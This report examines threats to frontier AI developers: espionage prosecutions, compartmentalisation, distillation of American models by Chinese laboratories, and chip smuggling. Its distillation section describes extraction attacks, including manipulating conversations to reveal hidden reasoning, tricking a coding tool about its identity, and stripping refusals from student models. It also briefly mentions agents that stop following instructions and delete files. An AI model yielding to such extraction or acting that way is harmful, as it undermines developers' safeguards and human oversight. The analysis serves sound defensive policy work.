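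In 2023 Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan. Prosecutors said documents showed plans to copy and upgrade Google's computing platform for China's needs. Business Today (2026) reports that he also applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*.

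In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage carries a longer maximum sentence, and prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He called the theft itself "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

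The seven theft convictions stand, although Ding is appealing. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a year in prison less a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). The executive can impose sanctions without the proof a criminal court requires, so they don't supply the evidence that the judge found missing. The trial established that one engineer could take thousands of pages from a rich and technically skilled company, but not that the Chinese state received any of them.

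The evidence of government involvement is much stronger in the Twitter case, from 2014 and 2015. Prosecutors charged two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, with acting as unregistered agents of Saudi Arabia. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, they allegedly gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents and critics of the government. Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and about $300,000. Prosecutors say Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up more than 6,000 accounts.

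In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent, money laundering and falsifying records, and acquitted him on several other counts. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison, but an appeals court later ordered a new sentencing. Alzabarah had flown to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, out of reach of the American courts, so the allegations against him remain unproved. This case involved personal data rather than research, and it endangered critics of the Saudi government. But a state could also pay an AI company's employee to copy a design document, just as it can pay a Twitter employee to look up dissidents.

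The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, is still open. On about 30 September 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room, which he had no authority to enter, and that on 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar device in a bag with his wallet. Prosecutors also allege that he used his wife's chatbot account to research how to build such a recorder.

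The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and on 6 November he pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

That count does not allege spying for a foreign state. The alleged Saudi links come from the argument over bail. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had been messaging Alfozan to recruit him for a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, and the Saudi consulate had offered to help fund his release. They also said the Saudi government had paid for his wife and baby to fly home, and a Saudi military officer had rebooked them after the first flight fell through. The defence replied that the officer was the wife's brother-in-law and that she had left because of her visa.

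Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk. On 24 November he granted bail of $1 million with an ankle monitor, saying "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. If the complaint is accurate, someone inside a leading developer recorded an executive room for a day or two with a cheap home-made device. There is no public evidence that a recording reached Saudi Arabia. The messages about a job, even if genuine, could also be ordinary recruitment.

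### When the suspicion is wrong

American prosecutors have also pursued researchers who turned out to have stolen nothing. In November 2018 the Department of Justice started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and other threats from China. In many of its cases against academics, prosecutors accused the scientist of failing to disclose Chinese ties on grant applications and other forms, but did not allege that the scientist had passed on a secret.

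Several of these cases failed, including three against researchers who did not work on frontier AI. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, after a first jury could not reach a verdict. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022. An appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Feng Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, in 2024.

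In late 2021, MIT Technology Review reviewed cases brought under the US Justice Department's China Initiative and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, but many others were awaiting trial or were abroad, so the remaining cases were not all failed prosecutions. Some cases were well founded. In November 2021, a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal American aviation technology. The department ended the programme in February 2022, saying that it had created a harmful perception of bias, but defended the prosecutors' motives.

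Screening employees is difficult partly because, if foreign agents are rare, even an accurate programme will flag far more innocent people than agents. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 10,000 employees with family abroad are working for a foreign state, and that a screening programme catches 90 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag nine agents and about 500 innocent people, and miss one agent. A company that dismissed everyone flagged would lose a great deal of talent to remove nine agents.

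Suspicion of scientists can also drive them, and their know-how, abroad. Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022, and found that 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, and not everyone who thinks about leaving does. One scientist who did leave was Qian Xuesen, who worked on rockets in California. The United States revoked his security clearance in 1950 because it suspected him of communism. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he led the development of the country's missiles.

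### Compartmentalisation and its price

A developer can rely less on judging employees' loyalty by limiting how much each of them knows. Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets into separate groups and giving each employee access only to the groups their work requires. A spy or a careless employee can then reveal only part of the research, and a thief who wants all of it needs sources who together have access to every group.

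Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this the central principle of their five insight security levels (ISLs). Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and applies in addition to RAND's matching level for model weights.

| Level | How the developer separates its secrets | Main limits on staff |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | No formal separation | Ordinary security rules |
| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it | Security training and exit procedures |
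| ISL3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | Monitoring for unusual behaviour; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption keeps compartments apart; the most sensitive work requires two people | Strict travel rules; staff report relationships and work remotely only from approved places |
| ISL5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments | Government-style vetting; no remote work on the insights; living quarters on site |

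The first two levels impose few constraints. The constraints become noticeable at ISL3, and at the top two levels they would change how a company works. ISL4, for example, rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. A frontier developer could instead run its own model inside each compartment, but that model would have access only to the information in its compartment.

The greatest harm from compartmentalization is probably to the research itself, because good ideas often come from combining results that different teams found separately. Ten compartments form 45 pairs, and a useful connection between any two will be missed unless someone can see into both. Teams may also repeat each other's failed experiments, and fewer outsiders can catch their mistakes. RAND's experts largely agreed that strong protection against states was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether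 a given company's secrets were worth the expense.

Staff abroad who sell a service, support customers or maintain servers can do their jobs without knowing how the developer trains its next model, so keeping that knowledge from them has almost no drawback. A research laboratory abroad is harder to separate, because its scientists need to exchange ideas with colleagues at home. The developer can give the laboratory self-contained projects based on published methods, but this makes it less useful and less attractive to the best researchers.

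## Copying a model by questioning it

Distillation lets a competitor learn from a model without stealing its weights or hiring its engineers. The competitor questions the model, called the teacher, and trains another model, called the student, on the answers.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into small ones that cost less to run, and OpenAI offers distillation as a service, as *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) points out. The dispute is about competitors, mostly Chinese, that distil American models in breach of the developers' terms of use.

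### From questions to a student model

Distillation through a paid service has four steps:

1. The distiller picks a skill, such as fixing software bugs, and writes thousands or millions of prompts that call for it. The teacher can write many of these prompts too.
2. The distiller sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, along with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if it can get it.
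3. It throws out duplicates, refusals and mistakes. It can test code by running it, and check a maths answer against a known solution.
4. It trains the student, which is usually a fairly capable model already, to produce answers like the ones that remain.

The last step comes in two forms. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the first form of training, the student learns to match those probabilities. If the teacher gives token v the probability p_T(v) and the student gives it p_S(v), training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum over the whole vocabulary, averaged over all positions in the text:

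Σ_v p_T(v) × log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

The sum is zero when the two models agree exactly, and grows as they diverge. In the second form, the student sees only the text that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote token y at some position, training reduces this quantity, again averaged over all positions:

−log p_S(y)

When a student model trains on text written by a teacher model, its loss on each token is small if it would probably have written the same token. Suppose the teacher gives "rises" a probability of 70 per cent, "increases" 20 per cent and "climbs" 10 per cent. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learns all three numbers at once, while a student trained on the teacher's text sees one word and needs many similar examples to learn the proportions. But if the teacher samples its text from its own probabilities, both methods push the student towards the same result. Averaged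 over many samples, the loss on text equals the mismatch between the two models' probabilities plus a constant that the student can't affect. A distiller can therefore make up for the noise in sampled text by collecting more of it.

Someone with the weights can use either form. A paying customer normally gets only text, which is enough for the second form. Some services have also returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, which helps a little, but a customer can't get the full list.

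A developer can also have the teacher clean its training data or grade the student's work, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank. Grading is useful for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts a task many times and training reinforces the attempts that score well. A good grader matters most for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as translating a large program into another programming language.

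A distiller can question a model in Virginia as easily as one in Abu Dhabi, so keeping data centres at home does not prevent this kind of copying. A foreign site matters mainly if a local company sells access to the model and checks the customers. Developers already face the same problem at home when another company sells access to their models. CNAS notes that Amazon promises its cloud customers not to share their prompts and answers with the companies that made the models. If a distiller uses Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon, Anthropic may see little or none of that activity.

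### The disclosures of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to Congress accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions, and that Chinese university laboratories were also using its models in ways that would help build competitors. In parts of the memo quoted in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI said that DeepSeek staff had written code to collect outputs automatically and had hidden behind third-party routing services. At about the same time, Google reported, without naming the culprit, that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract its reasoning.

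Anthropic published the most detailed figures eleven days later in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
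| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total, but its prompts were unusually well aimed. In some, it asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces text useful for training a reasoning model. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic caught it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

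Anthropic said it traced the accounts through network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It matched some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans. These details are specific enough to make the accusations credible, but the logs are private. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

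Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories bought access through resellers. The resellers open many accounts, spread customers' requests across them, and replace any account a provider bans. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

Congressional investigators looked into this trade in April. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* attributes their report to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, while CNAS attributes the findings on resellers to the House Select Committee on China. The investigators found that resellers use free software to disguise and reroute requests. Programmers had copied and modified two of these programs about 11,000 times. The resellers' major customers included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and two leading Chinese universities. Top listings on the shopping site Taobao offered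 access to Claude at a fraction of the official price and showed 50,000 transactions.

Most of those transactions probably had nothing to do with distillation. People in China buy access to Claude to write code or translate documents, and their ordinary requests help hide the distillers' traffic. CNAS found that one reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its normal business expenses.

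In September, a joint advisory from three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu) to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy. They said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi-K3 model on data from Claude Fable 5, and that MiniMax had tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into believing it was a MiniMax product.

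The agencies state their conclusions more firmly than their public evidence supports. They say DeepSeek's campaign ran from late 2024 to mid-2025, but their list of the models it distilled includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Their list for Moonshot includes an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone may download and use. The agencies may have classified evidence, but they don't explain in the advisory how they concluded that distillation was the core of the six companies' work.

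China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry argues that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies, and that calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The accused companies have said much less. CyberScoop could not immediately reach the three laboratories in February for *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities*, and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters in November.

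### What 16 million answers cost

If each of the 16 million answers had 2,000 tokens and the distillers paid $15 per million tokens (both figures are illustrative), the answers would contain 32 billion tokens and cost $480,000. This is about 0.6 per cent of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4, and about 9 per cent of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek published for its V3 model.

The real answers may have been much longer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges represented 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. At $15 per million tokens, these would cost $2.25 million to $6 million. The distillers probably paid less, because resellers charge less than the official price and some of the tokens may have been the distillers' own prompts, for which providers usually charge less.

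However, the price of the answers is only a small part of the cost of a competitive model. The distiller first has to train the student on an enormous amount of ordinary text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so 32 billion tokens of answers would add only about 0.2 per cent. Distilled answers are far more useful per token than web pages, but they do not replace this basic training.

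The American agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. But by Lambert's method, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude total 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, which would have cost at most about $54,000. DeepSeek may have taken much more from OpenAI, which has not published a total. Still, the cost missing from DeepSeek's figure is probably that of the research behind the answers, which other companies paid for, rather than what DeepSeek paid for the answers.

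CNAS says that even a third of the data the three laboratories extracted from Claude would be orders of magnitude larger than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek is thought to have used to fine-tune its R1 reasoning model. A third of Lambert's estimate is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times the R1 figure. Nearly all of the extracted data went to Moonshot and MiniMax, and DeepSeek's share was smaller than the R1 dataset.

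### How much of the model the student acquires

Someone who distils a model gets only a sample of its behaviour, unlike a thief who copies the weights and gets everything the model can do. Experiments suggest that how much the student model learns depends heavily on what the sample covers.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and skill, the models barely improved except on tasks that the training data covered well. The training had reproduced ChatGPT's confident style much more thoroughly than its abilities. The researchers concluded that a developer would gain more by improving the underlying model than by collecting more imitation data.

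Distillation works much better when the teacher's answers include its reasoning. In 2025, DeepSeek trained one copy of an open-weight model by reinforcement learning alone and another on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model. On a mathematics competition for American school students, the first copy solved 47 per cent of the problems, the second 73 per cent, and R1 about 80 per cent. The second copy came close to R1, a much larger model, with much less work than reinforcement learning would have taken. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could see all of its reasoning, and answers to competition mathematics problems are unusually easy to check.

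The findings of the two experiments are compatible. A student model can learn a well-defined skill quickly if the examples show how to do it and the model already has the basic abilities. It is much less likely to acquire broad knowledge, or good judgement in situations the examples don't cover. Coding and tool use, which Moonshot and MiniMax targeted, are the kind of skills that should transfer well.

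It is much harder to measure what distillation did for a real Chinese model. CNAS says a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Nobody outside the companies has the data to do it. CNAS argues that distillation must be working, because competent companies under fierce competition would not keep investing in it otherwise. But if the answers cost between half a million and a few million dollars, a company would sensibly buy them even for a small improvement, so the investment is weak evidence of a large one.

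Some people who want a tougher American response are also cautious about the size of distillation's effect. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, call it "unclear and disputed", because another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student model's earlier training and do not always improve the student. A reader replied that they treated distillation as a grave threat in the rest of the article while admitting that nobody knew its true impact. The White House also accepts that the copies fall short of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

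The best recent evidence that distillation has a substantial effect is a delay at Z.AI after American companies tightened their defences. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. If that is right, Z.AI was relying on answers from American models to stay on schedule. But the claim rests on one anonymous source, and Z.AI still released another model that month, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models about three times its size.

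Distillation is probably a useful shortcut for companies that already know how to build strong models. It saves them some of the work of producing good examples and graders, but it does not give them the original model.

### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that someone distilling a model can copy its capabilities without its safety measures.

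The way distillation works supports this. A student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contains refusals, and a distiller who wants a helpful model has a reason to filter them out. Many developers also run separate programs that screen questions and answers. These programs are not part of the original model, so a student can't learn them from the original model's answers. If the distiller then publishes the student's weights, anyone can train away any remaining caution.

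But safeguards also limit what the distiller can collect. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the distiller gets no explanation to train on. General skills, such as finding flaws in software, are probably the greater danger, because the teacher model demonstrates them in legitimate work and the student model can then use them without restrictions. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling the cyber capabilities of leading American models.

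A copied model can inherit some of the original's caution. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models produced less toxic text than the models they started from, because they had imitated ChatGPT's manner. A distiller can also add restrictions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

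### Is it theft?

American officials and companies often call distillation theft, but no court has settled whether it legally is. The distiller doesn't take the weights, and the developer provides each answer voluntarily, usually for payment. Copyright gives the developer little help, because American law protects only works with a human author, and a model's answers may not qualify.

Breach of contract is the simplest legal claim, since the developers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. But those terms are difficult to enforce against a company in China that signed up under a false name.

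Trade-secret law is less certain. It allows people to take apart a fairly obtained product to learn how it works, but not to obtain a secret through misrepresentation, so the false accounts strengthen the developers' case. The developers would still have to show that millions of answers, each of which they were willing to sell, add up to a secret. Just Security calls this a novel question, as do Wildeford and Bearman, although both support government sanctions. According to Just Security, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, may fit better because the distillers used fraudulent credentials to get past access controls. Prosecutors would be punishing how the distillers got in, so a company that distilled a model through an honest account would not have broken that law.

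American AI companies are also in an awkward position to complain, because they trained their own models on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. Authors and publishers have made much the same complaint about these companies as the companies make about DeepSeek. This weakens any general claim that learning from someone else's output is theft, though it doesn't make using false accounts acceptable.

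Export controls don't fit well either. CNAS explains that BIS does not treat answering questions over the internet as the export of a controlled item. If BIS put a distiller on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, an American company might still be free to sell it answers. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would direct the government to identify and punish distillers. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November.

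The White House announced in April that it would share information with AI companies and explore ways to hold distillers accountable. Lawfare doubted that this plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. By mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

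### Defences, and what they cost honest users

A single distillation request usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, which thousands of real analysts might send. The volume from one account may not stand out either. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily match. Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

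To look for these patterns, companies must examine more of what customers write. Detection works best when companies share what they see, since a distiller can divide its requests between several providers, but sharing conflicts with promises of privacy. CNAS suggests that companies exchange coded fingerprints of suspicious prompts instead of the prompts themselves.

Detection also produces false alarms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters wrongly flag fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a service handling 100 million honest requests a day would block 100,000 of them. Anthropic may also charge customers for blocked requests.

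The American security agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is less useful for training. This could work well against a real distiller, who might not notice until after training. But an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers without knowing it, which seems worse than an open refusal.

Developers also protect the model's full reasoning, the most valuable part of its output, by hiding it and showing customers a summary. Distillers try to get the model to reveal the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such operation, which began in early July 2026. The operators manipulated conversations until the model reproduced its reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases.

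OpenAI has since made its models' reasoning much harder to extract. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract earlier reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. If a customer edits an earlier message, OpenAI's system now deletes the reasoning that followed it, so the customer can't question the model about that reasoning in a new context. Anthropic estimates that its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Both companies measured their own defences, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects.

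Researchers disagree about how much it helps to hide a model's exact reasoning. OpenAI found that student models learned more from the exact reasoning than from summaries of it. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that approximate reasoning, pieced together from ordinary answers, can work as well as the hidden original if the distiller follows up with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's student models received only light reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference. A well-equipped laboratory would probably do more, so hiding the reasoning is likely to hold back less well-equipped distillers most.

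Honest users also lose information when they see only a summary of a model's reasoning. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents, because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. A summary may leave out that sign, and the agent may then delete files or send messages before anyone notices.

Identity checks burden customers before they start using a model. Wildeford and Bearman want providers to verify anyone who buys access in large volumes, much as banks verify account holders. Anthropic has tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters most often exploited the programmes for these groups. Honest members of these groups now face more paperwork. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products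 easy to use.

Most customers would avoid identity checks if the provider checked only large buyers, but resellers could open more small accounts or buy the credentials of customers who have already passed. Checking everyone would exclude people without suitable documents and some who have good reason to stay anonymous, such as journalists and dissidents. Abroad, the provider would also have to rely on company registers and identity papers that the host state controls.

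## Smuggling of AI chips

American export rules keep most of Nvidia's advanced chips from Chinese buyers. Most of those that reach China anyway seem to come by diversion, in which a company in a third country buys them as if for its own use and somebody then moves them to China without a licence.

### From the chip designer to the Chinese buyer

Nvidia designs the chips, and server makers such as Super Micro and Dell build them into servers. In a large smuggling operation, a front buyer in a third country then receives the servers and claims to be their final user. A broker finds the real customer and arranges to ship the servers on to them.

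| Stage | Main check | Why the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Vets its partners and inspects some large installations | Often has no direct dealings with the final user |
| Server maker | Compliance staff confirm who will use the servers | They rely on documents from the buyer and from their own sales staff |
| Front buyer | Company auditors or American officials visit the site | A visit shows what is there on one day |
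| Broker | Customs officers can examine shipments | They see few of the goods and may not be enforcing American rules |
| Buyer in China | Almost none | Chinese law does not forbid the sale of these chips |

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two main ways smugglers obtain chips. Some use shell companies to buy fairly small numbers from resellers. Others set up a real cloud company, buy much larger volumes directly from server makers or chip companies, and smuggle only some of them. A working cloud company is harder to recognise as a front because it has a genuine reason to order thousands of chips and can show inspectors the ones it kept.

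Compliance staff stop some orders. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes three men who allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 by falsely claiming that the users were in Thailand. One company's controls blocked the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. When one of the men drafted a sales pitch that mentioned Chinese customers, a partner allegedly replied "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." In the largest case so far, however, prosecutors say senior people at the supplier helped the smugglers.

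### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers that were really for customers in China, and that false paperwork named that company as the end user. After Super Micro delivered the servers, a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

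The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that most of the servers it ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so the total that reached China could be anywhere from about half of the $2.5 billion to nearly all of it. The only figure they give is for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went there.

Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion corresponds to about 80,000 chips, with the combined computing power of 141,000 H100s. If the charge is accurate, smugglers moved $510 million worth of hardware in about three weeks. At the same average price, that would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the total Microsoft has reported licences for in the UAE.

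Super Micro audited the buyer in August 2025. By then, prosecutors say, the real servers were in China, and the defendants had filled a warehouse with non-working replicas. They allegedly used some of the replicas again when the Commerce Department came to inspect, and surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing them.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. On 8 December, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced charges against a fourth man, Shuwei Shao. Prosecutors allege that he used his own companies to hide orders for customers in China and for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. One of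 those companies makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

Sun's plea makes it hard to deny that a scheme existed, but no trial has tested the amounts or what Liaw knew. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Taiwan have also charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro, with illegally exporting AI servers to China.

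### Chinese purchasing records

Chinese public institutions publish records of many of their purchases, and some of these records name restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Companies without the usual credentials supplied the chips as part of much larger contracts.

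C4ADS also used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about half a per cent of the sales in the Super Micro case. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the traffic, because it counted only chips that the documents named. The count would miss shipments that smugglers had falsely described, so the records are good evidence that the trade exists but not of how large it is.

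*PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the management school of Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought two H200s in October from a little-known Chinese supplier for about $123,000. Other parts of the university rented computing time on Nvidia chips. The university works on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, and has been on the Entity List, a US export blacklist, since 2001. A week later, CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had recorded purchases of restricted chips in recent years, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

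The records show little about how the chips entered China. The two H200s could have arrived under one of the licences that Washington has granted since January, although passing them to a blacklisted university would still have needed separate permission. A100s bought today may be old stock from before the controls of October 2022. A legal explanation is harder to find for H100s, because the controls began at about the time Nvidia started shipping them. Shenzhen University bought three in September 2026 for 769,800 yuan, or about $36,000 each at the exchange rate Baptista used. Several of Epoch's cases imply a manufacturer's price of $25,000 per chip, so the university paid a premium of roughly 45 per cent, which is hardly prohibitive.

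### Epoch's estimate from missing chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the whole trade. It covers chips physically smuggled into China up to the end of 2025. Epoch estimated this quantity in two ways, from the chips that went missing on the way and from the market for smuggled chips inside China.

For the first estimate, Epoch listed publicly alleged diversions from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. The listed diversions total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so nearly nine-tenths of the total depends on two unproved cases. The rest includes a few smaller cases with firmer evidence. In one, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

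Epoch then ran a simulation thousands of chip-smuggling histories long, in effect, by repeatedly drawing random values for everything it was unsure about. Each draw follows this formula:

smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China × accuracy of the reports ÷ detection rate

Epoch assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 unaccounted-for chips. It puts the accuracy of the reports at about 80 per cent. Its median estimate is that about 25 per cent of diverted compute has come to light. The simulation produced a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

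The detection rate has the largest effect on the result. The table shows the total divided by different detection rates, first with every allegation taken at face value and then with rough discounts. The discounted column counts Super Micro at 75 per cent and Megaspeed at 50 per cent, the midpoints of Epoch's ranges, and multiplies the total by 80 per cent for accuracy. This leaves 153,000 of the original 282,000.

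| Detection rate | All allegations at face value | After discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
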